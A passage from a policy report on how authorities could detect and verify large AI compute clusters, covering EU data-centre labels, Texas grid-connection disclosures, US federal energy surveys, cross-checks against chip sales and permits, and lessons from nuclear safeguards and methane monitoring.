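Reporting by building would solve the averaging problem but not the delay. Buildings 3 and 4 open on 1 January 2027 and would first appear in May 2028, more than 16 months later. From July 2027 until then, the latest declaration would show only a quarter of the campus's true power.

Open-source detection would do better during this period. In April 2027, an estimate from the cooling units would have a low end of 600 MW, almost three times the 210 MW that the operator would declare a month later. The Commerce Department's draft rule would have been faster still, because it required notice before each pair of buildings opened.

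Under the regulation, operators already report server capacity for the equipment in place on 31 December, not as an average. Applying the same rule to installed power would be a partial remedy, because the May 2028 report would then show 840 MW even for a campus that reported as one site. To learn about growth before it happens, an authority would also need notices of planned expansions.

### The rating scheme

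The Commission plans to use the reports to give each data centre a public label similar to those on household appliances. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters of the draft of 2 July 2026, describes grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The database would generate the labels automatically each year, with the first due by 15 August 2027.

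A label would make some information about individual sites public for the first time under the EU scheme. It would not reveal a site's chips, but its energy grade is based on PUE, so it could improve outside estimates of IT power. If a permit shows that a site can draw 1,000 MW of facility power, Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would put its IT power between 714 and 833 MW. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) defines grade C as a PUE above 1.25 and up to 1.35, so a grade C label would narrow that range to between 741 and 800 MW.

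This estimate would need care because the label uses annual PUE, not peak PUE. A site's first label could also be misleading, because operators may start the cooling before most of the machines arrive. The July draft would improve the underlying figures by requiring operators to measure IT energy at the racks, closer to the machines than before.

The draft would let data centres join voluntarily during design or construction. Linklaters expects the labels to affect access to green finance and public contracts, which may encourage some developers to join early. An early entry could show an AI overseer a campus before it opened, but a developer that preferred to keep its plans private could wait to join.

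Defence sites would remain exempt. The directive limits this exemption to data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, so a self-built cluster with both military and civilian uses must report. Linklaters says the July draft exempts data centres "supporting" those purposes. If the final text is that broad, an AI developer with a military contract might argue that its whole cluster is exempt.

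The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026. Peters (2026) criticised it the same day on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. According to The Brussels Times, the scheme keeps the 500 kW threshold, and the first labels should still appear in 2027. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to object before the scheme could enter into force. If that period began on the day of adoption and neither institution extended it, it ended around 21 November. There appears to be no public announcement of the outcome.

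The European Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centres. Its consultation is open until 14 December 2026, and the proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Standards could give authorities a stronger reason to find operators that don't report, but could also encourage operators to make their figures look better.

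The new scheme does little to improve the weakest field for AI oversight, the capacity measure that leaves out GPUs. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised an earlier draft for not addressing the efficiency of the IT equipment itself. Under the July draft, the Commission would have to review the scheme by 31 December 2028 and could then consider new measures of equipment performance and audits of some of the reported data. Unless the Commission acts sooner, the sample campus could run at full size for a year and a half before it decides whether to replace the capacity measure.

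## Using power-connection filings and energy surveys in the United States

American electricity filings can show a data centre before construction starts, whereas the EU database shows one only after months of operation. The owner of a large site must ask a utility for a connection before drawing power from the grid. This interconnection request states how much power the customer wants and where. Developers that build their own clusters must file one, just as cloud companies do. Texas law requires several additional disclosures in the request, and the federal government is preparing a national survey of operating data centres.

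### What large customers must disclose in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, directs the state's Public Utility Commission to set standards for connecting large customers to the grid run by ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which serves most of the state. The threshold is 75 MW of total load at a single site, and the commission may lower it. One aim was to make demand forecasts more credible. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.S.B. 6*, ERCOT expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, from a peak of 86 GW in 2024.

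A customer above the threshold must tell the utility whether it is making a similar request elsewhere in Texas. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, a House committee's version of the bill, limits this duty to requests whose approval would lead the customer to change, delay or withdraw its current one. The customer may withhold or anonymise competitively sensitive details, so the utility could learn that a duplicate exists without learning where it is. Requests in other states don't count, so a developer choosing between one site in Texas and one in Ohio would have nothing to disclose.

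The customer must also prove that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest. This proof is probably the most useful document in the file for an AI overseer because it ties the request to a plot of land and a legal entity. The entity may be a project company with an unfamiliar name, but land records and company registers can often link it to its parent company.

The customer must also pay a fee of at least $100,000 for the first study of how the new load would affect the transmission network. That is too little to stop the developer of a large cluster from filing five requests for the same campus. At the estimated cost per megawatt of CoreWeave's site in Norway, an 840 MW campus would cost roughly $32 billion. The committee's version has a stronger filter because it requires the customer to make a financial commitment before the utility can send a project to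 ERCOT for review, such as posting security in dollars per megawatt or paying for major equipment in advance.

Once connected, the customer must give the utility information about its on-site backup generation. The committee's version counts only generation that cannot export power to the grid and can serve at least 50% of the site's demand, which would be 588 MW for the sample campus. The largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup capacity than they need at full load, so a campus of that size with 500 MW of diesel generators might have nothing to declare. An outsider who read its air-quality permit would then know more about the generators than the utility learned from the disclosure.

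The commission published a draft of the implementing rule, section 25.194 of its regulations, in March 2026. The rule matters as much as the statute to anyone copying the Texas system, because the legislature left the commission to decide how much financial security to require, what evidence of site control to accept and when to allow refunds.

### What the grid operator may see

Under the committee's version, ERCOT may obtain any information that a utility collects from a large customer under the standards, to check compliance for transmission planning. Utilities must send ERCOT the information on backup generation without being asked. They may share a customer's disclosure of similar requests only with ERCOT and the commission. An authority that oversees AI would need a separate legal right to see any of this information.

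ERCOT could therefore know a campus's location, expected demand and the applicant's name before anyone else in government. It would not know which chips the applicant planned to buy or what it would use them for, because neither affects the transmission network much.

The financial commitment creates a second set of records, more useful than the request itself. A customer that posts security gets it back as it meets its "load ramp milestones", the agreed steps by which its demand will rise, and keeps operating for a set period. The customer therefore has a financial reason to prove that each stage has opened. For the sample campus, these records could show four steps of 294 MW each if the milestones matched the openings.

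Electricity bills also provide some independent evidence about a self-built cluster, because the utility has its own reasons to measure energy use correctly. They partly make up for the lack of a cloud provider's bills for accelerator-hours.

### Why a request is weak evidence that a cluster will exist

Interconnection requests describe planned projects, and those in the Texas queue can't all be built. In a single year, the queue of large customers rose from 56 GW to 205 GW, more than twice ERCOT's peak demand in 2024. Data centres made up about 70% of the total.

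A national forecast suggests that much of the queue is speculative. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that all US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, equal to a constant load of 74 GW. If data centres used 60% of their capacity on average, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the country would have about 123 GW of capacity in 2030, including existing sites. The Texas queue alone held about 144 GW of new data centres.

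The comparison is rough because some projects in the queue may open after 2030, and the forecast comes from a model of equipment shipments rather than metered electricity use. But if every request succeeded by 2030, Texas alone would have more capacity than is expected for the whole country.

Duplicate requests are one reason for the excess, which is why Texas now asks about them. Getting connected can take longer than constructing a building, so a developer has good reason to apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. If the owner of the sample campus applied at three Texas sites, the queue would contain 3,528 MW for a campus that needs 1,176 MW. An overseer who counted each request as a separate cluster would look for three when there was only one. Other requests come from landowners who don't yet have an AI company as a customer and hope an approved connection will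 attract one.

The US Energy Department has noticed that power-connection requests are hard to follow up. In October 2026 it told federal regulators that grid operators should be able to track continuously whether a project opens "or is delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department was concerned with who should pay for new power plants, but an AI overseer would need the same tracking to know which requests had become clusters.

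Until a grid operator offers that, an overseer can rank the evidence by strength. A connection request alone is a reason to look at a site. Proof of site control and a large payment per megawatt make construction likely. A refund for a completed milestone is good evidence that the machines are drawing power.

### Other states and the eastern grid

Many states are trying to discourage speculative requests, mainly through special electricity tariffs, which set the prices and contract terms for a class of customers. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes these measures as still taking shape in September 2026, complicated by public opposition to data centres, shifting state policies and the way utilities make money. Utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have less reason than a regulator to doubt a customer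 whose request would justify a new power line.

Oregon and Utah both passed laws on large loads in 2025. Oregon's House Bill 3546 puts data centres that can use more than 20 MW into their own class of customer and requires long contracts. Utah's Senate Bill 132 covers customers that expect to need at least 100 MW within five years. Both laws are about who pays for the grid, so they produce useful records only as a by-product.

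PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, is closer to having a true register. Federal regulators have approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

| Rule | Threshold | What goes on record | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
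| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW at one site | Power demand, similar requests, site control, backup generation | Utility, with access for ERCOT |
| Oregon House Bill 3546 | More than 20 MW | Contract of at least ten years | Utility, under the state regulator's terms |
| Utah Senate Bill 132 | 100 MW within five years | Request for service and contract | Utility and state regulator |
| PJM's register | 50 MW | Large customers, as reported by their utilities | PJM |

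Oregon's threshold is the lowest in the table and would include clusters well below 10^20 operations per second. PJM's 50 MW threshold is close to the power a cluster of Nvidia B200s needs to reach that speed. PJM's region includes northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio.

The eastern register is also useful for oversight because the utility makes the report, so an owner that wanted to hide a cluster would have to mislead its electricity supplier as well as the government. However, the register would not include information about chips.

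Proposed reliability standards for computing loads could extend this kind of oversight beyond the eastern grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical standards for the grid, has asked federal regulators to approve them. 商傳媒 reports that the standards would cover sites of 50 MW connected at more than 100 kilovolts. They are meant to prevent blackouts, but someone will have to keep a list of the sites to apply them.

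### The federal surveys

The US government has no measured total for data centres' energy use, so the Berkeley study estimates it from equipment shipments, the expected consumption of each device and simulations of cooling systems. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, is trying to replace such estimates with answers from operators.

The Energy Information Administration began its surveys of data centre energy use with three pilots on 25 March 2026. *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026) describes online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one data centre. A company with ten sites in Texas could therefore answer fully while reporting on only one.

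The pilots were voluntary because the agency ran them under a general approval for testing questionnaires, which doesn't allow compulsory questions. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April, the Energy Information Administration (2026) said it would test a revised questionnaire in at least three more states, finish both rounds by 30 September, and then develop a mandatory national survey. The questions covered annual electricity use, power usage effectiveness, cooling, floor area, year of construction, "server metrics" and on-site generation. To save respondents' time, the agency asked each site only some of them.

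Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for the mandatory survey in March. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) presented the agency's reply as a victory, although the agency had said only that it "currently" planned such a survey.

The EIA formally proposed the survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the new annual survey, Form EIA-872, would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours, which suggests a short form. By comparison, Commerce's draft rule on AI clusters implied 330 hours a year for each company. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the agency plans to run the survey later in 2027, with questions about 2026.

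The notice does not say whether companies must answer, despite the agency's statement in April. It also includes no list of questions, and Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots. In the notice, the agency promises to publish only aggregate figures and cites a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which allows an agency to use the answers only for statistical purposes. Even a perfect survey would therefore produce a reliable national total without identifying individual clusters to an AI overseer.

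Congress has created a second way to obtain the data. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act became law on 3 December (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The version the Senate passed would require utilities to report electricity sales to data centres separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). According to 商傳媒, the act also requires the EIA to revise Form EIA-861, its annual survey of utilities.

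This change may reveal more about individual sites than the new survey does. The EIA already publishes each utility's sales to homes, businesses and factories. If it also published sales to data centres, the figure for a small rural utility whose only data centre was an AI campus would be that campus's consumption. The figure for a large utility with fifty data centres would not show how much any one of them used.

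A House bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, would go much further. Introduced by Representative Eugene Vindman in late October 2026, it would have the EIA collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, including their owners and energy use. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. Fines that large would deter violations, unlike the Defense Production Act's maximum of $10,000. But if both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to introduce it again.

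### How a lawsuit stopped the cryptocurrency survey

The EIA's caution in 2026 follows a lawsuit over an earlier survey. At the start of 2024, the agency sent cryptocurrency miners, who run large data centres full of specialised chips, a compulsory survey about their electricity use. It wanted figures quickly, so it obtained an emergency approval that let it skip the usual public comments. Members of the industry sued, arguing that the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Kearney's Reuters report on the new pilots.

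A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey in February 2024, and the agency settled within days. It agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to start again with a normal comment period.

The law at issue was the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies to almost any federal form that goes to ten or more people or companies. An agency normally has to publish its plan, take comments for 60 days and get approval from the White House budget office. It can ask for emergency approval if, for example, the normal process is reasonably likely to cause public harm. The government can't punish a company for ignoring a form that lacks a valid approval number, and Form EIA-872 doesn't have one yet.

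The main lesson for anyone designing a reporting duty for AI clusters is to get the form approved before it is urgently needed. The settlement left the agency free to propose its questions again, and the miners did not establish that the government is barred from asking them. But by hurrying, the agency lost both time and the data. If an authority waited for an alarming new model and then sent out an emergency questionnaire, cluster owners could make the same argument the miners did.

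Under the slow route, questions that depend on a particular chip or format would also become outdated quickly. The EIA started its pilots in March 2026 and can't have answers from the full survey before 2027. The record for computing power at a single site doubles about every seven months, so it could double once or twice between the first draft of a question and the first answer.

Pilots like these are a good idea for AI reporting. European operators had trouble with units and with the server-capacity measure, and a trial with a few dozen companies might have exposed both problems before the law made reporting compulsory.

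### The sample campus in Texas

The owner of the sample campus would have to request 1,176 MW from a Texas utility before breaking ground in January 2026. That was two months before the commission published its draft rule, so the original request might not include the new disclosures about similar requests and site control. The utility would still know the location and power demand, because it needs both to plan the connection.

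| Source | When | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the utility | Before January 2026 | Location, 1,176 MW of facility power, planned stages |
| Utility's meter | From the first use of grid power | Actual consumption, stage by stage |
| Form EIA-872 for 2026, if approved | 2027 | Energy used in the campus's first three months |
| Form EIA-861, as revised | After the revision takes effect | The utility's total sales to data centres |

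The advantage of the power-connection request is that the utility would have it months before an outsider could count cooling units and more than a year before the first EU report was due.

The request is much weaker evidence of computing power. An overseer who read 1,176 MW as facility power and applied Epoch AI's usual range for peak PUE would estimate 840 to 980 MW of IT power. Even the correct figure would leave the peak computing rate uncertain by a factor of about two, because the utility's files don't identify the chips before or after the campus opens.

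The first federal survey could also mislead a reader about the campus's size. The campus has 294 MW of facility power in service from 1 October 2026. At 60% to 80% of capacity, it would use between 390 and 520 GWh by the end of the year. Someone who averaged that over the full year would get a constant load of 44 to 59 MW and conclude that the campus was an ordinary data centre. The form would need to require the month each stage opened, whereas the pilots collected only the year of construction.

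According to 商傳媒, the survey counts a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as a single facility, so the owner would file one form for all eight buildings. If the form asked for design capacity, which the EIA needs to apply its 1 MW threshold, the owner could initially report the planned 840 MW when only 210 MW was running. That figure would help an overseer anticipate growth but would overstate what the owner could train that month.

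Neither the survey nor the utility's files would show whether the developer was training a model, serving users or renting half the machines to a rival.

### When the power plant is on site

All of this assumes that the campus buys its power from the grid. Many AI developers don't want to wait for a connection, so they build gas plants beside their data centres. The utility then sees only the power that passes through its meter.

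Suppose the sample campus had 700 MW of gas turbines and asked the utility for the remaining 476 MW. An overseer who took the request as the campus's whole demand would estimate 340 to 397 MW of IT power, less than half of the true figure. If the campus generated all its own power and never connected to the grid, it would file no request, and Senate Bill 6 would not apply.

The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a campus with a very small grid connection. The committee's version covers customers that request an interconnection "where the total load at a single site" exceeds the threshold. Read literally, this includes a campus that draws 70 MW from the grid and generates the other 1,106 MW itself. The owner could argue that the load on its own generators is not the utility's concern. Defining total load as the site's full demand, whatever the source of the power, would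 remove the doubt for any site with a connection.

One provision in the same version would let the public see some private arrangements. A power company that wants to supply a new large customer directly from an existing plant must first notify ERCOT, which has 180 days to approve the plan, reject it or set conditions. The commission then posts the decision on its website, without confidential details. But the provision doesn't apply to new plants, so it doesn't cover a developer that builds its own turbines along with its cluster. It also doesn't apply to an existing plant if the customer's parent company already owned most of it at the start of 2025.

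Federal surveys differ in how well they capture on-site power. The revised Form EIA-861 would miss it, because a utility can report only what it sells. Form EIA-872 should capture it if the questions follow the pilots, which asked operators about on-site generation. An older survey, Form EIA-860, already requires owners of generating plants of 1 MW or more to report their location, capacity and starting date, and the EIA publishes most of the answers. An overseer could reconstruct the campus's true demand by combining the 700 MW from that survey with the 476 MW from the utility. Plants with no grid connection are exempt, so the survey would miss a fully independent campus, which is where an overseer would need it most.

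Permits then become the best evidence. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, so the owner of a large plant needs an air-quality permit from the state's environmental regulator. The application normally lists the number, model and rating of the turbines. In some states the owner also needs approval from a board that decides where power plants may go. Ohio's siting board, for example, reviewed the gas plants that the pipeline company Williams is building to supply Meta in New Albany. A new gas pipeline also needs a permit, which the Texas Railroad Commission issues for lines within that state.

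An analyst has to know where to look for these documents. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but many of its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Their permits are from Mississippi, so a search of Tennessee's files alone would miss them.

The permit for a campus without a grid connection will usually list more capacity than the data centre can use, because the campus needs spare turbines for maintenance and breakdowns. If the sample campus had 25% more capacity than it needed, the permit would show 1,470 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that converts to 1,050 MW of IT power, which is 210 MW too high. The analyst could correct the estimate by counting the cooling units.

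Fuel cells produce much less pollution than turbines, and their permits may be simpler and easier to overlook. Solar panels and batteries need no air permit, but enough of them to run the whole campus would cover tens of square kilometres and would be visible even in free satellite images.

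## Checking the declarations and finding clusters nobody declared

An authority can check an owner's declaration against meter readings, permits and satellite images, each of which shows part of the cluster. The owner may fail to report the cluster, report it late, give a false figure, or divide it on paper into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Some of these failures will be honest mistakes, as the implausible power figures in the EU database probably were.

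The table shows how each failure might look at the sample campus if a rule followed the Commerce Department's proposed timetable and its reporting form covered IT power and the number of chips.

| Failure | Example at the sample campus | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| No report | The developer files nothing | Satellite images, permits, power-connection requests, chip sales |
| False figure | It declares 420 MW of IT power instead of 840 MW | Electricity use, cooling equipment, chip sales, a site visit |
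| Late report | It first mentions the campus in October 2026 instead of April | Dated permits and images |
| Divided cluster | It presents each building as three or more clusters | The company's total chip purchases, a site visit |

### Comparing declared power with electricity and cooling

Suppose the finished campus has 840 MW of IT power and the developer declares 420 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a campus of the declared size could draw at most 588 MW and use at most 5,150 GWh a year. The real campus, running at 60% to 80% of capacity, would use 6,180 to 8,240 GWh, so the electricity bill would be enough to show that something was wrong.

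A smaller understatement is harder to catch. If the developer declared 672 MW, 80% of the true figure, the same bill would suggest a campus running at 75% to 100% of its capacity all year, which is unusual but possible. The highest load on the utility's meter is a better test than the annual total, because a campus of the declared size could not draw more than about 940 MW.

Cooling equipment provides a check that doesn't depend on the utility, but it is less exact. For xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that outside estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. A false declaration of 250 or 450 MW would also have fallen within that range. If four in five outside estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, one in five honest owners will appear to have declared the wrong figure, so a mismatch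 is a good reason to question the owner but not to impose a fine.

### Comparing declared chips with sales records

If the form asks for both the number of chips and the power, the authority can check one against the other. Epoch AI calculates IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to allow for other IT equipment. It considers this method more reliable than counting cooling units, but outsiders rarely know how many chips a site has.

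The sample campus needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per accelerator. If the developer declared 840 MW but only 200,000 accelerators, each would seem to need 4.2 kW, and the authority would know that at least one figure was wrong. A developer that halved both figures would pass this test, so the authority also needs a power or accelerator figure from a source other than the developer.

An authority could use chip sellers' records to add up the accelerators a company had bought, subtract those it had resold, scrapped or put in storage, and compare the rest with the total at its declared sites. It would need to allow about three months for new chips to go into service. A large surplus would suggest that the company had left out a site, understated one, or divided a cluster to stay below the threshold. This could reveal an undeclared cluster that no satellite had photographed, although it would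 not show where the chips were.

This check takes more work for companies that design their own chips. Google, for example, relies heavily on its own TPUs. These don't appear in the records of chip sellers such as Nvidia, so the authority would also need records from the companies that help Google develop and manufacture them. Nvidia's chips raise a smaller problem, since they often pass through a server manufacturer before reaching the owner.

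### Visiting the site and protecting staff

Inspectors can settle questions that documents leave open. Each building on the sample campus holds about 50,000 accelerators, or roughly 700 racks of 72. Inspectors could count the racks and open a random sample to check the chips. If 5% of the racks contained an undeclared type of chip, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those racks about 95% of the time.

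A visit is also the most direct way to expose a cluster that has been presented as several smaller ones. Each building on the campus has two and a half times the threshold's computing power, so the developer would have to present each building as at least three clusters to avoid reporting. Shared cooling and a single grid connection would cast doubt on that description but wouldn't disprove it, because the US texts define a cluster by its network, which inspectors could examine on site.

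Dated evidence can show that a report was late without a site visit. Under the draft's timetable, the developer should have reported the first two buildings by 15 April 2026. If it waited until 15 October and said it hadn't decided to build until that summer, free satellite images showing cleared land in January and finished roofs in early May would contradict it.

Employees may be the only independent source of evidence when a company makes false statements about things that nobody can photograph or count, such as how it uses its cluster or restricts access to its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is less certain because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblower protection should also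 cover contractors, because many of the people who install machines at a self-built site work for other companies.

Penalties should fit the type of failure. A fine that grows each day gives a late owner a reason to report soon, while a deliberate false statement calls for a much larger fine. An owner that finds its own mistake should be able to correct it with little or no penalty, or it may prefer to repeat the mistake every quarter. Baker and colleagues say that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. An owner that turned inspectors away would then face a penalty even if nobody could prove what was in the building.

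### Estimating how many clusters are on neither list

An authority can also compare the full list of declared clusters with a list of clusters that outsiders have detected. Suppose owners in one country have declared 18 clusters, outsiders have detected 12, and 10 are on both lists.

| | Detected | Not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Not declared | 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
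| Total | 12 | Unknown | Unknown |

The authority knows of 18 + 12 − 10 = 20 clusters. Outsiders found 10 of the 18 declared clusters, or 56%. If they were just as good at finding undeclared ones, their 12 detections would be 56% of the true total. The estimated total is therefore 18 × 12 / 10 = 21.6, so one or two clusters are probably on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they trap in one round and counting how many they catch again in the next.

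Comparing the two lists shows that outsiders missed eight declared clusters and that owners failed to declare two that outsiders detected. The authority can write to the owners of those two without waiting for a better estimate of the total number of clusters.

With such small numbers, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 20 to about 25. The estimate also depends on matching the lists correctly. If one of the ten matches were two different clusters, the authority would know of 21 clusters and the estimated total would rise to 18 × 12 / 9 = 24. Such mistakes are likely for a cluster like Meta's Prometheus, which occupies several buildings with different owners.

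The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that outsiders are equally likely to detect a cluster whether or not its owner has declared it. Suppose the country also had four clusters that their owners kept secret and outsiders could not detect. They would not change the 18, the 12 or the 10, so the estimate would stay at 21.6 even though the true total would be about 26.

Size can make the estimate too low even if nobody hides anything. Large clusters are easier to see, and they tend to belong to well-known companies that are more likely to report. Imagine a country with 10 large clusters and 24 small ones:

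| | Declared | Detected | On both lists | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Small clusters | 8 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| All together | 18 | 12 | 10 | 21.6 | 34 |

The combined lists have the same 18, 12 and 10 as before, but the country has 34 clusters. Estimating each size group separately gives the right answer in this example. In practice, an estimate of 24 based on a single match would be very unreliable, but it would at least indicate to the authority that most of the missing clusters were small.

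If the outsiders copy addresses from published declarations, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Skipping declared sites to search for others reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. With six matches instead of ten, for example, the estimate would be 36. Both sides should therefore finish their lists before anyone compares them, using the same date and the same definition of a cluster.

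### What nuclear inspectors have learned

Nuclear safeguards have combined declarations with outside evidence for decades. States declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check them. IAEA analysts compare the declarations with inspection results, commercial satellite images and trade information, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

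In 2024, the IAEA spent 14,777 days in the field on 3,155 verification activities. It had 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards, so it spent an average of about 11 days on each. At that rate, inspecting the 31 AI sites above the US threshold would take about 330 days a year, which a small team could do. The IAEA supplements its visits with satellite images, and it acquired 1,768 images in 2023.

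The IAEA separates two findings that an AI authority should also keep apart. One is that a state's declared material remained in peaceful use. The other, called the "broader conclusion", is that all of its material did, which means that the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The agency reached the broader conclusion for only 75 of them, and for 61 others it could vouch only for declared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the number was still 75 a year later, with 63 states still under evaluation. Even with inspectors and decades of practice, it is much harder to show that a state has declared everything than to check what it has declared.

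Undeclared sites can also remain unexplained for decades. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran still had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three locations, which were part of a programme that ran until the early 2000s.

Outside evidence can't fully replace access. In June 2026, the head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that inspections in Iran had stopped in February because of the war and had since resumed only at the Bushehr power plant. The agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. It also has no access to North Korea's sites and says it therefore cannot confirm whether they are operating or what they are for.

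Nuclear safeguards also show the risk of exempting anyone below a threshold from checks. Under an agreement drafted in 1974, states with little or no nuclear material did not have to submit an initial report or accept inspections, so the IAEA had no good way to check that they had so little. Its board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness. Fifteen states still had the old terms in 2024, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. An AI rule would have the same gap if the authority had no right to question an owner that claimed to be below the threshold. A yearly declaration of total accelerators from every company that owns more than a few thousand would close much of that gap, including for divided clusters.

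IAEA inspectors can find uranium particles long after nuclear work has stopped, and they took 633 environmental samples in 2024. A training run leaves no such particles, so an inspector who arrives after it has ended may find only racks that could equally have been serving users. But AI reporting should be easier to enforce than nuclear reporting in two respects. A large cluster needs hundreds of megawatts, which makes it harder to conceal than a few kilograms of uranium. Companies must also obey the courts of the country regulating them, whereas governments can refuse to let IAEA inspectors in.

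### What methane measurements have revealed

Declarations can be wrong without anyone lying, as methane reporting shows. Oil and gas companies often calculate their emissions from standard figures for each type of equipment instead of measuring them, and official inventories rely heavily on similar methods.

The satellite MethaneSAT, which operated for about a year before losing contact in June 2025, measured emissions in 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. The total was 50% higher than in two widely used inventories. Emissions were three times the inventory figure where gas made up at least 20% of the energy produced, but 30% lower in regions that produced mostly oil. Gizmodo reports that a US senator opened an investigation after the satellite's figure for the Permian Basin, the country's largest oil field, was nearly four times the official estimate.

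The measurements have weaknesses too. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* reports criticism that the team gave each region's emissions intensity as a single figure, without a margin of error. These comparisons also test inventories, not individual companies' reports.

Colorado is a closer parallel to AI declarations because it compares measured emissions with what companies report to the state. Operators must either use measurements in their own inventories or apply a state factor that corrects for the usual gap between reported and measured emissions (*Colorado Ongoing Basin Emissions COBE Measurement informed inventory results*, 2025). To calculate the 2026 factor, researchers measured emissions from the air with three technologies. Twelve operators with about 77% of the state's facilities took part (*Colorado Ongoing Basins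 Emissions COBE Measurements and Source Attribution*, 2025). In one example from the project, the researchers expected a facility to emit up to 8 kg of methane an hour but measured 15 kg from the air.

Anna Hodshire, one of the researchers, told Capital & Main that operators weren't necessarily trying to get away with anything, because "a traditional inventory only knows how much you tell it". A reporting form for clusters also contains only what operators report, and if it uses the wrong measure, as the EU's does for GPU servers, even honest answers will mislead the authority.

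An AI authority could adapt Colorado's default factor. If the owner of the sample campus refused to let anyone verify its IT power, the authority could record the upper end of the outside estimate, 1,176 MW, until the owner proved that the true figure was lower. This would work only if a higher figure had a drawback for the owner, such as a larger fee or more frequent inspections.

Two differences limit the comparison. Aircraft can directly measure methane, the substance Colorado wants to reduce, whereas outsiders can measure only a cluster's heat and power use and must estimate its computing power from those. Colorado can also calculate an average correction from many similar facilities, but there are only a few dozen clusters, with eight main owners, so an average would be a poor guide to any one of them.

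The loss of MethaneSAT shows the risk of relying on a single observer. An authority that checked declarations only against Epoch AI's free database could lose that source if the group ran out of money or changed its priorities.

### What research on AI verification proposes

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and establish that there are no undeclared ones. The second task requires them to account for all the work at known data centres and to rule out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The proposals apply to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not affect small users.

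The researchers describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They list satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

Power meters would build most directly on declarations. The owner would declare the jobs it had run, and inspectors would rerun parts of them on separate, trusted machines to check the results. They would then compare the computing needed for the declared jobs with the total implied by the meters. A large difference would suggest that the owner had left something out. Baker and colleagues expect the three hardware methods to be possible to circumvent until engineers make substantial progress, whereas staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start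 with relatively little preparation.

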